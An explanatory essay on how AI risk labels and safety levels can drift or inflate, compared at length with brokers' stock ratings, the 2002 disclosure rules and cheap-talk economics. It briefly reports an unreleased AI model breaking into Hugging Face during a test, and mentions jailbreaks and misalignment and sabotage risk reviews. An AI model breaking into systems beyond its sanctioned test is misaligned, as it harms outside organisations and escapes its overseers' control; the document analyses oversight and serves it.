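# Drift and Inflation in AI Risk Labels and Safety Levels

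## What AI risk labels are and what it means for one to drift

An AI risk label is a word or level, such as "High", "Critical", "ASL-3" or "very low risk", that summarises how dangerous its issuer judges an AI model to be. Most issuers are the companies that build the models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first scheme in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its first that December. These schemes cover only the worst outcomes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model that gives poor medical advice can therefore carry a reassuring label.

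Label drift is a change over time in what a label means, what evidence it requires, or what follows from it, while the word stays the same. Someone who learned what "High" meant two years ago may misread it today, especially if they act on the label without reading the documents behind it, as many people do.

### Who issues the labels, and who reads them

A developer defines its risk levels in a safety framework, a standing policy that also commits it in advance to what each level will trigger. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy and Google its Frontier Safety Framework. The label for a particular model usually appears in its system card, the safety document published with the model (a fuller successor to the "model card"). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers hallucinations, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and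 many other topics before its chapter on the most dangerous capabilities, which begins on page 71. Since February 2026 Anthropic has also published risk reports. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), these come out every three to six months, cover all the company's publicly deployed models together and include a judgment of the overall level of risk.

Developers do most of the labelling themselves. OpenAI, for example, defines the risk levels, chooses the tests and assigns the labels for its own models. It starts with automated tests, each with an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI picks in advance and treats as a sign, but not proof, that a model may have reached a level. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders, weighs the results with other evidence and can ask for deeper study, including by outside experts. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness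 Framework* (2025), the group also judges how much risk remains once protections are in place, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

AI risk documents are long, and often only the label gets repeated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long. Its argument about misalignment (the danger that a model acts on aims its makers did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims, and it uses phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" to mark the strength of each. A day later, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security professionals, reduced the report to one sentence: two of the four threats had moved up in severity, though neither had passed "low".

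Journalists also shorten label definitions, sometimes by following the developer's own simplified wording. OpenAI's formal definition of "Critical" in cybersecurity includes a model that can, with no human help, build working attacks on undiscovered flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced the first model to get the label, opens by saying more plainly that Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems". Two days later, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) gave general readers much the same wording. The paraphrase is fair, but it omits the condition about severity levels.

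Other readers have more at stake. For customers, the label affects what they can buy and how well it works. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and warned everyone else that extra safety checks might slow or stop legitimate work. Regulators have to compare a company's terms with a statute's, which may have different meanings. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning of the term, and uses separate documents to address laws such as California's SB 53, which may define it by specific thresholds. Staff can act as a check because at least 200 Anthropic employees receive each risk report unredacted and could object if the public version were misleading.

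Rival developers also read the labels and may change their own protections in response. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic, by contrast, commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's protection if it is clearly better and Anthropic could match it at similar cost.

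A label can stop work inside the company. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and that it was pausing any internal activity with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that monitoring of Astra's tool use, in place since the same day, adds roughly 20% to the computing required. The label was not the only reason for the extra computing, since another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Still, a severe label slows a developer's work, costs it money and tries its customers' patience.

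### Three things that one word can rate

"This model is high-risk" might describe what the model can do, which protections it needs, or how much danger remains once those protections are in place. Developers have a separate term for each.

A capability threshold is a described ability that should trigger stronger safeguards once a model has it. It applies to the model without its protections. To check whether a model has crossed one, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* likewise describes levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". Google calls these main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, which can mislead anyone comparing companies, because OpenAI uses "critical" only for the upper of its two levels.

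A safeguard standard is the set of protections a developer requires at a given level, such as filters on dangerous requests, checks on who gets access, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) has referred to a safeguard standard since October 2024. Before then, "ASL" could also refer to the models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes these standards as technical and operational measures.

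Residual risk is the risk that the issuer judges to remain after safeguards, which Anthropic describes as the "leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". Terms like "low" and "very low" in a risk report describe residual risk.

In tests with its refusals switched off, a hypothetical model called Barrow broke into 14 of 20 well-protected computer systems with no human help. Its developer blocks such requests from ordinary customers, exempts forty vetted security firms, and monitors all use for signs of an attack. Outside testers spent six weeks trying to get past the block and found one way through, which the developer closed. The developer can honestly write that Barrow's capability is "Critical", that the required safeguards are in place, and that the remaining risk is "low". One newspaper may then correctly report that the company has released a model it rates Critical, while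 another correctly reports that the company considers the same model low-risk.

The ratings can also change independently. If testers find nine more ways past the block next month, Barrow's capability will be unchanged, but "low" will no longer be a safe description of the risk. If thieves copy the model itself, the block on customers' requests won't stop them from using it.

Real cases are similar. OpenAI called Astra Critical and, in the next paragraph, judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". This means that the safeguards passed, but it doesn't specify how much risk remains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives all three ratings in one paragraph. The model has "CB-1" capabilities, which means it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Fable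 5.1 gets the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, and the risk of catastrophic harm is "low rather than very low". That last rating is about misalignment, not weapons, so a reader who combined it with the first would attribute to Anthropic a judgement it didn't make.

The two names in that title show why capability and safeguards need separate labels. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the later versions of Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access. Some documents clearly separate capability from safeguards. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 gives capabilities, mitigations and overall risk a row each in its summary table, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System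 Card* (2026) covers capabilities and safeguards in different parts.

An auditor has a further reason to keep the three apart, because a "low" rating can be given for quite different reasons. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's "low" rating for misalignment in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the rating, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards. A "low" based on limited capabilities probably won't last long, since the next model will be more capable, but one based on strong safeguards might last longer.

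### Five kinds of drift

Suppose that Barrow's developer goes on using the same scale for some years. Its labels could drift in any of five ways.

| Kind of drift | What changes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition drift | The description behind the word | "Critical" used to mean breaking into well-protected systems; now it means breaking into them within an hour. |
| Evidence drift | The tests, or the marks that count as a pass | Ten successful break-ins out of 20 used to make a model Critical; now it takes 18. |
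| Consequence drift | What the label obliges the developer to do | "Critical" used to halt training; now it requires a memo to the board. |
| Compression | How far the labels separate one case from another | Nine of the last ten models are "High", though the strongest is far more dangerous than the weakest. |
| Softening | The phrase, while the facts stay put | "Serious risk" becomes "elevated but manageable risk". |

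Definition drift is the easiest kind to catch if the developer keeps its old versions public. Anthropic does, and its changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Not every edit is suspect. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) reworded a threshold about AI doubling the rate of progress because the old wording could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity. OpenAI's definitions may change too. Constantin reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023.

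Evidence drift is harder to see because the pass mark can change while the definition stays the same word for word. Auditors can't simply require that the tests never change, because tests can stop being useful. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, so the test can no longer measure improvement. OpenAI also worried about contamination (the chance that a model was trained on test material), so it built a new version from 20 more recent flaws. Developers have to replace tests that are no longer useful, but each replacement can make the label harder or easier to earn.

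With compression, each label may be defensible on its own, and the problem shows only when someone compares them all. Softening fits the general definition of drift least well, since the wording changes without any change in the facts. It belongs on the list because it also leads a reader who compares this year's label with last year's to the wrong conclusion.

Moving a model to a different label for good reason is not drift. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. If "low" still means what it meant in February, the scale worked as intended.

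Inflation is drift in the issuer's favour, and its direction depends on what the issuer wants people to believe. It raises stock ratings, so that weaker and weaker shares are rated "buy", but lowers AI risk labels, so that more and more dangerous models get mild ones. An "inflated" risk label therefore understates the danger, although the term suggests exaggeration. Drift that goes against the issuer's interests isn't inflation. Barrow's Critical label, for example, would drift this way if the developer lowered its threshold from ten break-ins to five.

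### The comparison with stock analysts

Stock analysts research companies and rate them "buy", "hold" or "sell" for investors. Over time most ratings came to be "buy", so investors could learn little from the word. AI risk labels are similar in some ways. The issuer has an interest in which label is chosen, the scale has only a few steps, and much of the audience reads the label but not the research behind it. If those conditions made "buy" less informative, they could do the same to "High" or "low risk".

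The comparison may fail in two places. The first is that analysts rate other firms' stocks, while developers rate their own models. This probably makes the AI case worse, because the conflict of interest is direct and the rater can't be separated from the company whose product it rates. It may help in one respect, because a developer can test its model in ways no outsider can, for instance with the refusals removed.

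The other is that AI capability really does rise. Shares cannot all do better than the average share, so an analyst who recommends nearly all of them as market-beaters must be wrong about many. AI models have no such limit. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, High and Astra Critical, and its tests point to a real difference between them. On the 20 recent flaws, OpenAI found that Astra got its own code to run far more often than Sol did, and Astra also discovered two unknown flaws in the process. If every leading model from now on is rated Critical, those ratings may be correct, and a count of labels would not be enough to show inflation. The scale would still suffer from compression, because customers and regulators could no longer use the label to tell leading models apart.

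## How stock analysts' ratings bunched at "buy", and what a disclosure rule changed

Most of the analysts whose ratings bunched at "buy" worked for brokerage firms. In the 1990s the usual scale had five steps, from "strong buy" down to "sell", although firms used many different names for them. Researchers often group the five steps into buy, hold and sell.

Barber, Trueman and colleagues (2006), in *Buys, holds, and sells*, studied 438,000 recommendations that 463 brokers issued on more than 12,000 companies between January 1996 and June 2003. The share of buys rose from early 1996 until mid-2000. At the peak, 74% of recommendations were buys and 2% were sells, according to the University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004), a press release about an earlier draft of the paper. The remaining 24% or so were holds.

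Other counts found even fewer sells. Regulators relied on a study that found eight sells among 6,000 recommendations in 1999, or one in 750. *Missing the Mark* (Barney, 2004), a law review note, takes the 1999 figure from a newspaper column by John Bogle, founder of the fund company Vanguard, so it deserves less weight than the larger study. Some firms had no sells. In the year before Morgan Stanley's overhauled scale drew notice, its analysts had 64% buys, 36% holds and no sells, according to Institutional Investor, a finance magazine.

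Some of those buys were probably sincere, and even correct, although the ratings were compressed whatever the reason. *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations* (Madureira, 2004) compared the rating scales of 30 large firms and found that, before 2002, many brokers either measured a stock against the whole market or named no benchmark. Without a benchmark, "buy" can mean only that the price will rise, which may be true of most shares in a booming market. Analysts also choose which companies to follow, and a 2001 paper from the securities industry's trade association defended them by arguing that critics ignored this choice. An analyst who came to dislike a company's stock could stop covering it and never publish a "sell".

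### Why so few analysts wrote "sell"

Investment banking was the main suspected cause. A company that sells new shares to the public pays a bank to manage the sale, and the bank often employs an analyst who rates the same company. If that analyst has just told investors to sell the shares, the bank may not win the next deal. Madureira estimated the size of the effect from 256,469 new recommendations issued between July 1995 and December 2003. Before the rules changed, an underwriting relationship between a company and the analyst's employer raised the odds of a favourable rating by 50%, other things being equal. For example, a 70% chance of a favourable rating would have become 78%.

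This bias is real but too small to explain all of the bunching, because ratings were already generous where no such relationship existed. Barber and colleagues found only a small difference in the share of buys between the large banks that regulators later punished and all the other brokers. This suggests that the problem was industry-wide and that removing a few bad firms would not have solved it. The banking business could still be to blame, since the other brokers wanted deals too. Madureira found that only one of the 20 largest unpunished brokers had no underwriting business.

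Some analysts had a personal stake in the deals. In 2002 NASD, then the brokerage industry's self-regulator and now part of FINRA, banned bonuses tied to a specific banking transaction. Firms asked what would happen to contracts that already promised such pay, according to FINRA's *Notice to Members 02-39* (2002). In the settlement papers for Lehman Brothers, regulators described pressure on analysts to help win and keep banking clients, and concluded that it damaged the integrity of the analysts' reports. Jack Grubman, an analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, allegedly kept recommending the telephone company WorldCom after its financial trouble was plain, so that the bank would keep WorldCom's business.

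Analysts also depended on companies for information, and a manager who disliked a rating could stop returning the analyst's calls. Samuel Hayes, an emeritus professor at Harvard Business School, told Institutional Investor that analysts "go out of their way to obscure the real recommendation" to protect their sources and their new business. The Wall Street Journal had reported on this pressure years earlier, in a July 1995 article headlined "Many Companies Press Analysts to Steer Clear of Negative Ratings".

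Trading commissions also encouraged optimism. Any investor with money can act on a "buy", but only people who own the shares or can bet against them can act on a "sell". A broker that earns a fee on each trade will therefore tend to earn more from "buy" ratings.

Analysts still had to rate companies they disliked, and many chose "hold". Madureira's evidence for this comes from share prices, which show that before the rules changed, investors treated a "hold" as bad news, as they would if they understood it to be a polite "sell". This was definition drift, because "hold" had taken on a more negative meaning while its written definition stayed the same. Investors who didn't know this kept shares that the analyst expected to do badly.

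### What the rules of 2002 required

Technology shares crashed in 2000, and many small investors lost heavily over the next two years. Congress held hearings titled "Analyzing the Analysts" in the summer of 2001. On 10 May 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US markets, approved NASD's new Rule 2711 and matching changes to Rule 472 of the New York Stock Exchange. Nearly every US securities firm that dealt with the public belonged to NASD and so had to follow the new rule.

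Four of those duties concerned the ratings. A broker had to define each rating in its research reports, and the definition had to fit the plain meaning of the word. For example, the two regulators said a "strong buy" could mean that the stock's price is expected to rise at least 10% faster than others in its sector over the next 12 months. They also ruled out the old code by advising that a "hold" should not mean or imply that an investor should sell.

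Every report also had to give the percentage of all the broker's rated stocks that fell under buy, hold and sell, current to the end of a recent quarter. In the regulators' example, a report might disclose 58% buys, 15% holds and 27% sells. This is distribution disclosure, and an AI developer could publish a similar table for its risk labels. A broker that used other words, such as "outperform", had to decide for itself which of the three categories each rating belonged to. The percentages describe the firm as a whole, so one very generous analyst could go unnoticed among stricter colleagues.

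Alongside each percentage, the broker had to disclose what share of the companies in that category had been its investment-banking clients in the past 12 months. If 20 of the 25 companies it rated "buy" had been clients, it would report 80%. That figure means little until a reader compares it with those for the other categories. If clients made up 80% of a broker's "buy" ratings but only 5% of its "sell" ratings, the reader would have reason to ask whether the broker was favoring its clients.

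Finally, once a stock had carried a rating for a year, reports on it had to include a graph of its daily price. The graph covered up to three years and marked the date of every change in the rating or price target, so readers could see whether the analyst had lowered them before or after the price fell.

The rules required brokers to define their ratings from 9 July 2002 and to publish the percentages and the graph from 9 September. They also stopped bankers from supervising analysts or approving their reports, and barred brokers from promising favourable ratings to win business. For 40 days after a company's first share sale, the banks that managed the sale could not publish research on the company, except for reports on significant news.

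Barney argued that the rules were drafted so broadly that the disclosures would give the public little useful information, and that regulators should instead have made it easier for investors to sue analysts for fraud. His objection is fair to the extent that publishing a percentage punishes no one. But a lawsuit deals with one bad rating at a time, and when three-quarters of all ratings are buys, the problem may not lie in any single rating.

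In 2015, FINRA replaced Rule 2711 with *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, which keeps all four duties in much the same words. The definition of a rating must now state its time horizon and any benchmark, which closes part of the gap that Madureira described. Other parts of the new rule are looser. For example, the minimum quiet period after an initial public offering is now ten days.

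### The Global Settlement and its end

While the new rules were coming in, regulators also pursued the largest banks directly. In December 2002, ten of them agreed to the $1.435 billion Global Research Analyst Settlement: $900 million in penalties, $450 million for independent research and $85 million for investor education. The main court judgments came in October 2003, and two more banks joined later, bringing the total to twelve. The banks also accepted ongoing restrictions that in some respects went further than the rules. For instance, they had to physically separate research from banking and have a chaperone present when the two sides talked.

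Those restrictions have now ended. The remaining banks asked the court to lift them, arguing in part that Rule 2241 had replaced them, and the SEC consented on 5 December 2025, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). A federal judge granted the request in the Morgan Stanley case on 16 December, according to NYU's case summary, *SEC v. Morgan Stanley & Co. Incorporated* (2025).

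Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, warned in the Wall Street Journal that the change could make analysts corrupt again, and argued in particular for keeping the chaperones. FINRA's chief executive, Cook, replied in *Time to Move On* in January 2026 that Rule 2241 covers more than 250 other firms with some research business, while the Settlement covered only twelve. He added that in 2014 analysts at several of the twelve had improperly sought work on a share offering even though the restrictions were in force. Cook was defending his own organisation's rule, but the 2014 case is evidence that chaperones were not enough.

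The rating disclosures remain in place after the end of the Settlement because they come from the research rules, but they could still change. FINRA has streamlining those rules on its current agenda and was still gathering views in late 2026. SIFMA, the industry's trade body, has asked for more freedom over format. Its *Form Meets Function* (2025) calls the graph's contents helpful to investors but the required line graph too rigid. The three changes it describes would not remove the percentages.

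### How much of the fall in buys the rule explains

Buy ratings started to decline two years before the disclosure rule required anyone to publish percentages. The University of Michigan's figures cover the periods before, during and after the change. The hold figures below are the remainder after subtracting buys and sells.

| Approximate date | Buy | Hold | Sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000 | 74% | 24% | 2% |
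| Mid-2002 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| End of 2002 | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| Mid-2003 | 42% | 41% | 17% |

The share of buy ratings fell 14 percentage points in the two years to mid-2002, or a little over half a point a month. In the next six months, when disclosure of rating distributions began, it fell another 15 points, more than four times the earlier pace. The decline then slowed to half a point a month again. The share of sell ratings followed the same pattern in the opposite direction, rising three points in the two years and then nine in the six months.

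Barber and colleagues concluded that the fall was due "at least in part" to Rule 2711. Reuven Lehavy, one of the four economists, also attributed it partly to a worsening economy and a falling stock market. This caution is sensible because share prices dropped sharply in 2002, and *Aggregate Analyst Sentiment in the Long Run*, LeCompte's summary of the paper for investors, describes analysts as followers of the market who are most bullish when prices are high. But buy ratings had been falling slowly through two years of poor markets, so the market alone is unlikely to explain the sudden drop in the half-year when the rule arrived.

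The effect of disclosing the distribution of ratings is harder to separate from the effects of other events in those six months. Brokers also had to define their ratings and keep bankers away from analysts, and the largest were negotiating with prosecutors. The rule applied to practically every broker, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with.

Madureira compared the ten Settlement banks with all the other brokers. Before the rules, the two groups spread their ratings in almost the same way. Afterwards both issued fewer buy ratings, but the ten banks became twice as likely as the others to rate a stock negatively, and had about as many negative ratings as positive ones. All of these brokers had to publish their rating percentages, so disclosure alone can't explain the gap. Penalties, publicity and the threat of further cases probably caused much of the change at the ten banks.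 Barber and colleagues' finding of little difference between the groups is compatible with this, because it concerns only buy ratings and most of their study period came before the rules.

### The same stocks under new names

The percentages moved so fast partly because several of the largest brokers each re-rated every stock they covered in a single day. Madureira found that eight of the ten Settlement banks replaced their scales in 2002, all with three-step ones. Four switched on 8 September, the day before they had to start publishing their percentages. When each bank switched, it withdrew all its existing ratings and issued new ones.

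The day before switching to a new rating scale, each of the eight banks rated fewer than 2% of its stocks negatively. Afterwards, seven of them had roughly 20% or more in the bottom category. The banks covered almost the same companies as before, and those businesses had not all changed overnight. At those seven banks, more than 90% of the stocks now rated negatively had been at least a "hold" under the old scale. More than 40% of the stocks now rated neutral had been buys or strong buys.

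This change can be seen as making the ratings more honest. If "hold" had often meant "sell", moving those stocks to the bottom category only made the label match the opinion. Share prices support this reading. Once the new scales were in place, investors stopped treating a "hold" from the ten banks as bad news and reacted that way only to explicit sells. Some "hold" ratings from other brokers still seemed to mean "sell". The mass re-rating itself did not produce the usual price rises after good ratings and falls after bad ones, apparently because investors saw little news in it.

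On the same day, seven of the eight banks changed what a good rating meant by starting to judge each stock against its own industry or sector. For example, suppose an analyst expects a hypothetical software company's shares to rise by 8% and its sector to rise by 12%. The analyst could rate the stock a "buy" on Friday, under a scale with no benchmark, but the same forecast would make it an "underperform" under Monday's new scale. The broker's published share of buys would fall even though the analyst was no more pessimistic.

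This was also definition drift, but brokers made the change openly and for a defensible reason: a rating relative to a sector is easier to check. Relative ratings also make a balanced spread more natural, because about half of a sector will usually do worse than the middle stock. But some of the fall from 60% to 45% came from the new definitions rather than from lower optimism, and we can't tell how much from the percentages alone.

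Tseng and Wilson (2019), in *Changes in Recommendation Rating Systems, Analyst Optimism, and Investor Response*, also connected the fall in optimism with the new scales. They looked at ratings issued around mergers and share offerings, when a bank has most to gain from pleasing a company, and found that optimism fell mainly among analysts whose employers had moved to three-step scales. But brokers chose whether to switch, and those most determined to reform may have been the most likely to do so. Many brokers also softened the bottom step of the new scales by naming it "underperform" or "underweight", and according to one press article, the word "sell" had almost disappeared.

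### The buys come back

Chen and Chen (2013), in *Brokers' Stock Ratings Distributions and the Returns from their Stock Recommendations*, followed the reports of 50 large brokers from 2003 to 2011 and found that the share of buy ratings was rising again, even though a rule required each broker to publish that share.

By 18 June 2026, analysts had 12,840 ratings on the large US companies in the S&P 500 index. Of these, 59.4% were buys, 35.7% holds and 4.9% sells (Butters 2026, *Where Are Analysts Most Optimistic on Ratings for S&P 500 Companies*). The share of buys was above its five-year average of 55.8% and on course to be the second-highest month-end figure since at least 2010, behind the previous month's 59.5%. Even consumer staples, the sector analysts liked least, had 43% buys and 9% sells.

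That is almost exactly the split of mid-2002, just before disclosure began, though the comparison is rough because the older figures also cover thousands of smaller companies. The share of buys is well below the 74% of 2000. But if disclosing the distribution of ratings was meant to keep them evenly spread through shame alone, it has not done so after two decades.

A high share of buys does not necessarily indicate bias, however. Chen and Chen found that brokers with more buys made more accurate earnings forecasts, and that their "buy" ratings on newly covered companies earned higher returns. They concluded that these brokers were largely choosing better companies to cover, much as the trade association had argued in 2001. The share of a broker's buys that went to its banking clients was a better warning sign, because brokers with a high share made less accurate forecasts and their upgrades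 to "buy" earned lower returns. That share fell over the period, which may be the rule's more important success. Checking who received the good ratings is therefore a better test for bias than counting them.

### A more even spread and less information

Before the rule, a broker's percentage of buys helped to predict the value of its ratings, and the ratings it seldom gave were more valuable. Barber and colleagues compared brokers by this percentage and tracked the stocks that each had upgraded or downgraded. Stocks that the least generous brokers upgraded to "buy" returned an average of 0.5 percentage points a month more than those the most generous upgraded, or about 6% over a year. Stocks that the most generous brokers cut to "hold" or "sell" returned 0.46 percentage points a month less than those the least generous cut.

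Few investors could have made money from this. The strategy required many trades, and their costs might have wiped out the gains. The effect also came disproportionately from small companies. Both gaps narrowed after 2002.

*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) studied the combined effect of the rules and the Settlement. It found that buy ratings became rarer and more informative, while neutral and negative ratings became more common and less informative. Overall, recommendations became less informative. Many brokers had by then moved from five-step rating scales to three-step ones.

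The rarity of a rating probably explains much of this pattern. Suppose a broker covers 100 companies and rates two of them "sell", both close to bankruptcy. A client who sees "sell" learns that the company is in serious trouble. After the reform, the broker rates 20 companies "sell", including the same two and 18 that may lag slightly behind their sectors. The ratings are spread more evenly, but the client can no longer tell which two companies are in danger. Clients lose a similar distinction at the top when "strong buy" and "buy" merge.

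Madureira's earlier paper had concluded, more favourably, that the new balance did not make ratings less informative. But its data ended in December 2003, and tests that needed six months of later returns could use only recommendations issued up to June of that year. The 2009 paper, which Madureira co-wrote, is the better guide. In 2012 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed the research and found that the reforms were generally associated with better recommendations. Kadan and colleagues' results are consistent with that finding on bias. A banking tie no longer made a positive rating more likely, although analysts with such a tie were still reluctant to issue a negative one. Ratings can become both less biased and less informative if the people who issue them show less favouritism but also draw fewer distinctions.

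Many analysts have since restored one of those distinctions by naming a "top pick" among the stocks they rate "buy". Birru, Gokkaya and colleagues found in *Are Analyst "Top Picks" Informative?* that a portfolio of these stocks earned an abnormal return (the return beyond what its risk would predict) of 17.6% a year, and that the picks were worth more to investors than ordinary buys. They also warned that conflicts of interest can affect which stocks analysts pick. The table of buys, holds and sells that brokers must publish has no separate line for top picks.

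The rule made ratings more even for a time and let readers see when a broker rated nearly everything a "buy". But the percentages can't show whether a rating is any good, since a broker could publish a perfectly balanced table by assigning ratings at random. Economists found the loss of information only by comparing ratings with later share prices. Nobody can yet check AI risk labels in the same way, because the catastrophes they concern have not happened.

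## Why rating scales drift, and in which direction

When nobody can check labels against outcomes, the best guide to how they will move is what their issuers stand to gain or lose. Economists have a standard model in which someone who knows the facts sends a message to someone who must act on them. They call the message "cheap talk" because sending it has no direct effect on either party's payoff and the reader can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the sender will in effect report only which of several ranges the truth falls in, however precisely the sender knows it. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected mistakes in the proof, but the theorem still holds.

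### Why a conflict of interest shrinks a scale

Suppose the danger of an AI model is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Readers want their caution to match the danger, so they want to respond to a danger of 0.6 with a caution of 0.6. The developer wants them to be slightly less cautious, by an amount *b*. If *b* is 0.1, the developer wants a caution of 0.5 for the same model. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between readers' actual caution and the level that side wants.

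This developer has two labels, "low" for dangers under 0.5 and "high" for the rest. Readers who see "low" know only that the danger is between 0 and 0.5, so they choose a response of 0.25, the midpoint. For "high" they choose 0.75. A developer whose model has a danger of 0.55 wants a response of 0.45, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, so it writes "low". Every developer whose model has a danger below 0.6 does the same.

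Readers eventually notice that "low" now extends to 0.6, so they respond to "low" with 0.3 and to "high" with 0.8. Developers then prefer "low" for models up to 0.65. The boundary keeps rising in ever smaller steps until it settles at 0.7, where a developer gains nothing by switching labels. "Low" then covers 70% of cases instead of half. The theory describes only this endpoint. The steps towards it are an illustration, but they show how a definition can drift without anyone deciding to change it.

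With more labels, each one must be narrower than the next milder one by 4*b*. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes, derives this step by step. If *b* is 0.05, three labels can cover 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13 of the scale, running from mild to severe. A fourth would need a width below zero. In general, *N* labels are possible only if

*b* < 1 / (2*N*(*N* − 1)).

A conflict of 0.02 therefore allows five labels, 0.05 allows three, 0.1 allows two, and 0.25 allows only one, which tells readers nothing.

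Readers can trust a label only if the developer issuing it would not gain by swapping it for the next milder one. On a fine scale, the swap makes readers only slightly more relaxed, which is what the developer wants, so it chooses the milder label. The developer has no reason to do this on a coarse scale, because the swap would make readers far more relaxed than even the developer wants. The more the developer's interests conflict with the readers', the further apart the labels have to be, and the fewer of them fit on the scale.

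A developer that publishes a five-step scale may therefore convey only two or three steps' worth of information. Readers in this model are never fooled on average, because they know the developer's bias and allow for it, but they lose detail, as investors did when most ratings were "buy". Dean notes that it is always possible that readers will ignore the labels altogether. The wording of the labels doesn't matter in the model, and Dean says the names of football teams would work as well. The model can therefore explain why a scale compresses, but not why its language becomes more flattering.

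### Why the words themselves inflate

Writers inflate their language when some readers take it literally. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, added such readers to the cheap-talk model, with stock analysts as their main example. Suppose an analyst thinks a share is worth $100 but wants investors to value it at $105 on average. A quarter of the investors believe whatever the analyst writes, and the rest know how much the analyst exaggerates. If the analyst writes $120, the first group values the share at $120, the others subtract $20 and value it at $100, and the average is $105.

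In this version, the average response is exactly what the analyst wants, although most investors have worked out the true value. The fewer literal readers there are, the more the analyst has to exaggerate. If one reader in ten were literal, the analyst would have to report $150. Exaggerating further would push the average response above what the analyst wants, because the experienced investors would take the extra dollars as real good news.

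If every reader allows for bias, a conflict of interest only makes a bank less credible, so the bank should want to separate its analysts from its bankers without being told to. But if some readers are credulous, the bank profits from the conflict and may keep it. Kartik and colleagues used this argument to justify compulsory separation, which protects the credulous readers and leaves the others no worse off.

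Language also becomes inflated when senders face deterrents to lying, such as legal penalties, the work of faking evidence or a bad conscience. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, found that stronger deterrents reduce exaggeration. But when a scale has a top, some senders will always bunch at the most flattering message, however strong the deterrents are. Every set of risk labels has a mildest word, so if this result applies, senders would bunch there.

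Inflation can also push an honest issuer to inflate its own labels, because readers who expect exaggeration will discount a truthful statement too. If most developers write "low" for a moderate risk, one that writes "moderate" will seem to be admitting to something worse. It can avoid this misunderstanding only by writing "low" as well.

AI developers also have test results that outsiders can't see. In *Private Languages*, Bertomeu (2026) studied senders who lose something by departing from such private reference points, for example an analyst's own valuation model. When the conflict of interest is moderate, readers learn more from a label and a number tied to the reference point together than from either alone. When the conflict is small, the label alone works better. Bertomeu takes the reference point as given, but notes that a sender may have influenced it beforehand, for instance by choosing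 the inputs. An AI developer can do the same by choosing its own tests, and evidence drift can begin this way.

### Credit ratings became stricter, at least for companies

In all of these models, the researcher decides in advance which way the sender leans. Real issuers can have reasons to lean either way, and credit ratings are a well-studied case. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) rate how likely borrowers are to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. S&P's scale has 21 steps, called notches, from AAA down to C. If the borrower's money were the only influence, ratings should have become more generous.

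For company debt, rating agencies apparently did the opposite. *The Declining Credit Quality of U.S. Corporate Debt* (Blume, Lim and Mackinlay, 1998) found that standards became stricter between 1978 and 1995. *Have Rating Agencies Become More Conservative?* (Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo, 2011) estimated how S&P's ratings from 1985 to 2009 depended on a company's debts, profits, size and similar facts, then measured how ratings changed over the years for companies alike in these respects.

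By 1995, such a company got a rating about one notch lower than in 1985, and by 2001 and 2006 the gap was two and three notches. A company rated AAA in 1985 would have earned only AA− in 2009. One rated BBB would have fallen out of "investment grade", the upper part of the scale, within 20 years. That matters because many pension funds and money-market funds can buy only investment-grade debt.

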